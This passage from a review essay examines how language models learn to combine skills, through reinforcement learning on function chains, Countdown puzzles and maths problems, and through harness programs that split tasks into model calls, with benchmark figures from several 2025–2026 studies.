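The amount of data needed grows faster than the number of iterations, because the batch size in the proof also grows roughly like S². The number of accepted attempts therefore grows like S⁴. The theorem covers only accepted attempts, but the model also has to make the rejected ones. If it starts with an even chance of the right choice at each step, and each wrong choice halves the chance of success, the average acceptance rate is $0.75^S$. That is about one attempt in 315 for 20 steps and one in 100,000 for 40. Training on short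 chains first would avoid many of these rejections, since about one attempt in four succeeds with five steps.

In that example, the right choice has a ratio of 2 at every step, however long the chain, because a model can often recover from a single mistake. With parity, if the model scans 30 bits and decides whether to include each one, a right decision helps only if the other 29 are also right. If each decision starts as a 50/50 guess, the ratio exceeds 1 by about one part in 537 million.

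Barzilai and colleagues think that parity is unusual and that partly correct work earns some reward on most reasoning problems. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the ratio in a real language model. Their simplified model also makes the same choice at a given step for every problem, whereas a real model's choice depends on the problem.

### Training on parts and on combinations

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed this for nested string functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused 24 of those functions and added ten routing rules that determine which earlier results each step uses. For example, a third function might receive only the first function's output, or the first two outputs joined together.

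In their two-stage training, the model first learned from correct worked solutions, then practised with a reward for the right final string. When both stages used only three-function combinations, the second stage raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points. The gain on unseen combinations averaged about 40 points across tested depths of up to eight functions. The gain was much smaller on combinations the model had trained on.

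Kong and colleagues then varied what the model was trained on in the second stage. Every version started from the same model, which had been trained on three-function solutions, and received 300 training updates. They tested each version on unseen combinations of four functions.

| Practice with rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Combinations of three functions | 42.6% |

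Part of the gap may come from the amount of practice, since an attempt at a three-function problem uses three functions and an attempt at a single-function problem uses one. Another experiment suggests that this doesn't fully explain it. The researchers removed eight of the 24 functions, and every combination that contained them, from the practice problems, and accuracy on problems with those functions dropped. Adding the eight back as single functions didn't carry over well to deeper combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them recovered much of the lost accuracy.

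The same was true of routing rules, though with these, simpler combinations helped more than deeper ones. This fits the staircase results on parity-like functions, where learning is faster when each stage adds only a little to the previous one.

Results also depend on which skills the worked solutions cover. In one comparison, the solutions covered either all the functions or all but four, while the practice problems covered every function in both cases. After practice, accuracy on combinations of three functions that the model had trained on was 98% with full coverage and 96% with four functions left out. On unseen combinations of three, it was 55% and 36%. So rewards did not fully make up for skills missing from the first stage, as Barzilai and colleagues' bound would suggest, because a model that rarely uses a skill correctly has few successes to learn from.

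Practice helped most when it used combinations that were absent from the worked solutions. For someone with a fixed budget, this suggests using the solutions to show every function in at least one combination, and using the practice for other combinations. The evidence comes from one artificial task and mostly from two runs per setting. Kong and colleagues also compared an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning-trained version on 643 maths problems, and the reasoning-trained version combined short sequences of skills in more varied ways. This comparison is only suggestive, because variety in the written reasoning doesn't show which training data produced it.

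### Arithmetic puzzles with a missing pattern

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses the Countdown puzzle, which asks for an expression that reaches a target by combining a few given numbers, each used once, with the four basic operations. For example, 8, 8, 3 and 3 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The expression's pattern, here A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), shows how its operations fit together.

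The usual way of generating such puzzles favours easy patterns. A random generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Most generators also discard answers outside 1 to 99, which removes far more multiplications and divisions than additions. Park and colleagues instead picked the pattern first and then found numbers to fit, so that every pattern appeared about equally often.

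Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers, with rewards for correct expressions but no worked solutions. The table shows the share of new puzzles that each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (trained) | 94% | 95% | 98% |
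| 5 | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 | 41% | 45% | 45% |

The models' skills transferred to longer puzzles, though allowing 32 attempts is generous. The smallest model soon produced most of the five-number patterns at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

A second experiment held the length fixed. Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C and everything built on it, such as A/B + C + D and A/(B + C) + D, then trained the smallest model on the rest. It learned to solve puzzles that needed the missing patterns, first A/B + C and then the four-number versions. Before training, the model could write such expressions but almost never did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. So it learned from the rewards when to use a combination it had never practised. It already knew the operations, and the other training puzzles used them in many other combinations.

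Some patterns stayed harder than others. The next table shows how often four-number expressions of each shape were correct when the last operation was subtraction or division.

| Shape of the expression | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers − two numbers | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Three numbers − one number | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| One number − three numbers | 73% | 76% | 86% |
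| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the "one number, then three" rows to a lookahead bottleneck. To write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), a model must commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the part that makes the division useful. In the "three, then one" rows, the model writes the complicated part first.

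Park and colleagues call this bottleneck a fundamental barrier, which seems too strong for these results. The gap is 16 points for the smallest model on division but only 3 for the largest, and on subtraction the largest model does slightly better with the supposedly harder shape. Balanced expressions have a more consistent advantage, scoring highest in every column. The bottleneck also disappeared when the researchers trained on worked solutions, so it probably comes from learning from rewards. A model that has to find correct solutions by trial and error will find the easy shapes first and practise them most. Park and colleagues suggest adding a few structurally hard puzzles after a model has made its early gains.

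### Mathematical skills that have to merge

The training puzzles in Countdown were already combinations. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the harder case in which a model practises two mathematical skills separately and then needs both at once. They wrote generators for 40 types of problem in areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics. For each experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards on 1,000 problems.

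In one pairing, the model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial. The test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.

Training worked well on the separate skills. Accuracy on geometry problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, the gain was usually small, around 6 points, and the polynomial pairing gained nothing. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Most of that gain disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two practised skills with a neighbouring one, so the transfer depended on practising the right skills.

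Solving these problems takes more than running one skill after the other. Someone who can factor polynomials and find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 still has to notice that shared factors matter in both cases. Sun and colleagues designed the test that way, but it means that a failure could reflect a missing idea as much as an inability to combine skills. The model is also small and dates from 2024, and far stronger systems now solve open problems in mathematics. OMEGA is therefore evidence about what separate practice on 1,000 problems teaches, but it is little evidence about the limits of what models can do.

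### When the parts change inside a chain

He and colleagues also show why separate practice transfers poorly, by comparing single operations on data structures with chains of them. They bound the chance of failing on a chain by the error rate on single operations multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor measures how much more often certain situations arise in a chain than in practice, and it is at least as large as the number of steps.

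Suppose a model makes mistakes on only 0.1% of its single-operation practice problems, and all of them involve one kind of input, such as a list that has just lost its first item. If 1% of the practice problems have this input, the model gets 10% of those wrong. A chain that contains four such inputs will then fail about 34% of the time.

Some situations never arise when a model practises single operations. When a calculation splits into branches, several operations may be ready at once, and the model must later retrieve the result of each branch. On such tasks, perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing about accuracy on the whole calculation. Like the grid and lookup experiments, the coverage factor implies that the training data has to include examples in which parts are combined.

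He and colleagues also found that the gains from training on chains carried over to other structures built from the same operations, such as lopsided search trees. On longer problems, models trained with rewards did better than models trained on worked solutions. A model trained on solutions written by a program did well at the lengths it had trained on but much worse beyond them.

Transfer was weaker when the test needed new skills. Accuracy improved only modestly on new tasks such as search trees and graphs over points in several dimensions, and stories about clinic appointments or space travel that the model first had to turn into a tree or graph problem. OMEGA gave a similar result for problems that look familiar but need a different method. Accuracy on these mostly stayed near zero, and on matrix rank problems it fell from 70% to 40% because training had strengthened the usual method.

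In a small test on real software tools, He and colleagues found that practice on requests needing one function call again transferred poorly to requests needing several. Practice on requests needing several calls also worked for those needing one.

### Programs that call a model on each piece

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and puts the model inside an ordinary computer program, often called a harness. The program controls what text the model sees in each call, stores the answers and may combine them. To apply five operations to each of 200 short strings, it could make 1,000 calls, each with one string and one operation.

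Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that a harness, the outer program that calls a model, can get compositional generalisation from networks that are otherwise poor at it. A good harness makes every call resemble something in the model's training data, even when the whole problem does not. They expect that without such a harness, every new domain will need its own training data. They observed the effect when they trained recursive language models, which can write code that calls a language model on parts of the input.

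Suppose the model learns to add up the amounts on 50 receipts by writing a loop that reads one receipt per call. The loop and the individual calls are the same for 5,000 receipts. Counting the complaints in 5,000 letters has the same structure, with a different question in each call. Zhang and Khattab describe such tasks as equivalent from the model's point of view, which is why a lesson learned at one length or in one field should carry over to others. The argument is persuasive for tasks like these but less so for a problem with an unfamiliar structure, because a model that has never needed to merge two branches must still work out that the program should do so.

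Splitting a task into separate calls also has drawbacks. If each call fails one time in a thousand, 1,000 calls contain at least one error 63% of the time. Making each call three times and taking the majority answer would cut that to about 0.3% if the errors were independent, but it would triple the computation. Splitting can also remove context that a call needs. For example, a call that can't see last week's letter may not be able to interpret a new one that says "as I explained last week, this is unacceptable".

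*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, an October 2026 study from the AI company Prime Intellect, applied the idea to questions about images. The harness gives the model tools to crop, enlarge and measure parts of a picture, according to *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026). The model can then replace one hard question about the whole image with several easy ones about details, which normal image encoding often blurs.

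The test had 2,000 questions. The researchers measured how often a model was right on a single attempt, which reflects its reliability, and how often it was right at least once in eight attempts, which reflects how many of the questions it can solve at all. Without the harness, larger Qwen models were more reliable than smaller ones but could solve about the same number of questions.

With the harness, the Qwen models could reach clearly more questions, but their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or fell slightly, because they used the tools erratically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna improved on both measures once it had at least a medium allowance of reasoning. At the highest setting, the figures were:

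| GPT-6 Luna | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Right at least once in eight attempts | 75.4% | 82.4% |

The harness raised the share of questions the model could solve by about seven points, but nearly a fifth remained unsolved. The model solved many of the newly solved questions on only some of its eight attempts, so finding a workable way to split a question did not mean that it could do so again. It also used the tools more when it reasoned more, so the gains required more computation per answer.

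A harness can raise a model's score without splitting the problem. *VISTA* (He, 2026) describes a harness that stores every image the model has seen, in its original form, and lets the model look back at them. The harness adds memory, and it raised Claude Opus 5.0's score from 40.68 to 100 on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. To attribute a gain to composition, a study therefore needs a comparison with a harness that has the same memory and tools but doesn't split the problem.

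### Whether the network or the program composes

Whether a system's success shows that its network can compose skills depends on who splits the task into steps. If a person writes a loop that applies five operations in order, the program composes the operations and the network carries out each one. The system then handles all 100,000 string tasks after learning ten operations, which is the saving in data that the theory predicts. But this shows only that the network can carry out single operations. The same is true of prompts in which people demonstrate how to break a command into parts.

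If the model writes the program, the network has to choose the parts and their order, and the computer only runs it. This is close to the situation that Barzilai and colleagues analyse, with calls in place of skills, so rewards on final answers should be able to improve these choices under similar conditions. In *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) expect the next big improvement to come from models that learn to split tasks themselves, because they think today's models are already strong enough on the pieces.

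Marincat's results suggest why splitting a task can help even when the network is capable of all of it, since the restricted systems differed from the open ones only in what each module could read. A program that gives each model call only one receipt similarly prevents the model from relying on irrelevant patterns in the other 4,999, so part of a harness's benefit may come from withholding information.

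Evidence from coding suggests that the strongest models depend less on having a harness (the outer program that runs the model) made for them. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) discusses results from the finance company Ramp, which ran coding models both in their makers' harnesses and in a simple generic one that only lets them type commands. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of the tasks in its own harness and 73.0% in the generic one. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, fell from 52.4% to 42.6%.

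The pattern is loose, though. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same score on an index of general ability, but in the generic harness Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8. The comparison also doesn't test models without a harness, because even the generic one lets a model run code, save files and work in stages. A strong model may be better at using those basic tools to split up a task itself.

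A network can also learn behaviour that first depended on an outer program. *Harness-Zero* (Song, 2026) used specialised outer programs, called harnesses, to correct a model's actions during training, then trained the model on the corrected attempts. Before training, the model solved an average of 23.3% of tasks across office work, tool use and science in a plain harness, and 41.7% in the specialised ones. After training, it solved 44.3% in the plain harness. Song also counted 28 kinds of behaviour that the original model showed only with the specialised harnesses, and the trained model recovered 82.3% of them on average.

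Composition can move from the outer program into the model's weights. This takes training data, because the model needs corrected attempts for each kind of behaviour, whereas the program needs none once someone has written it.
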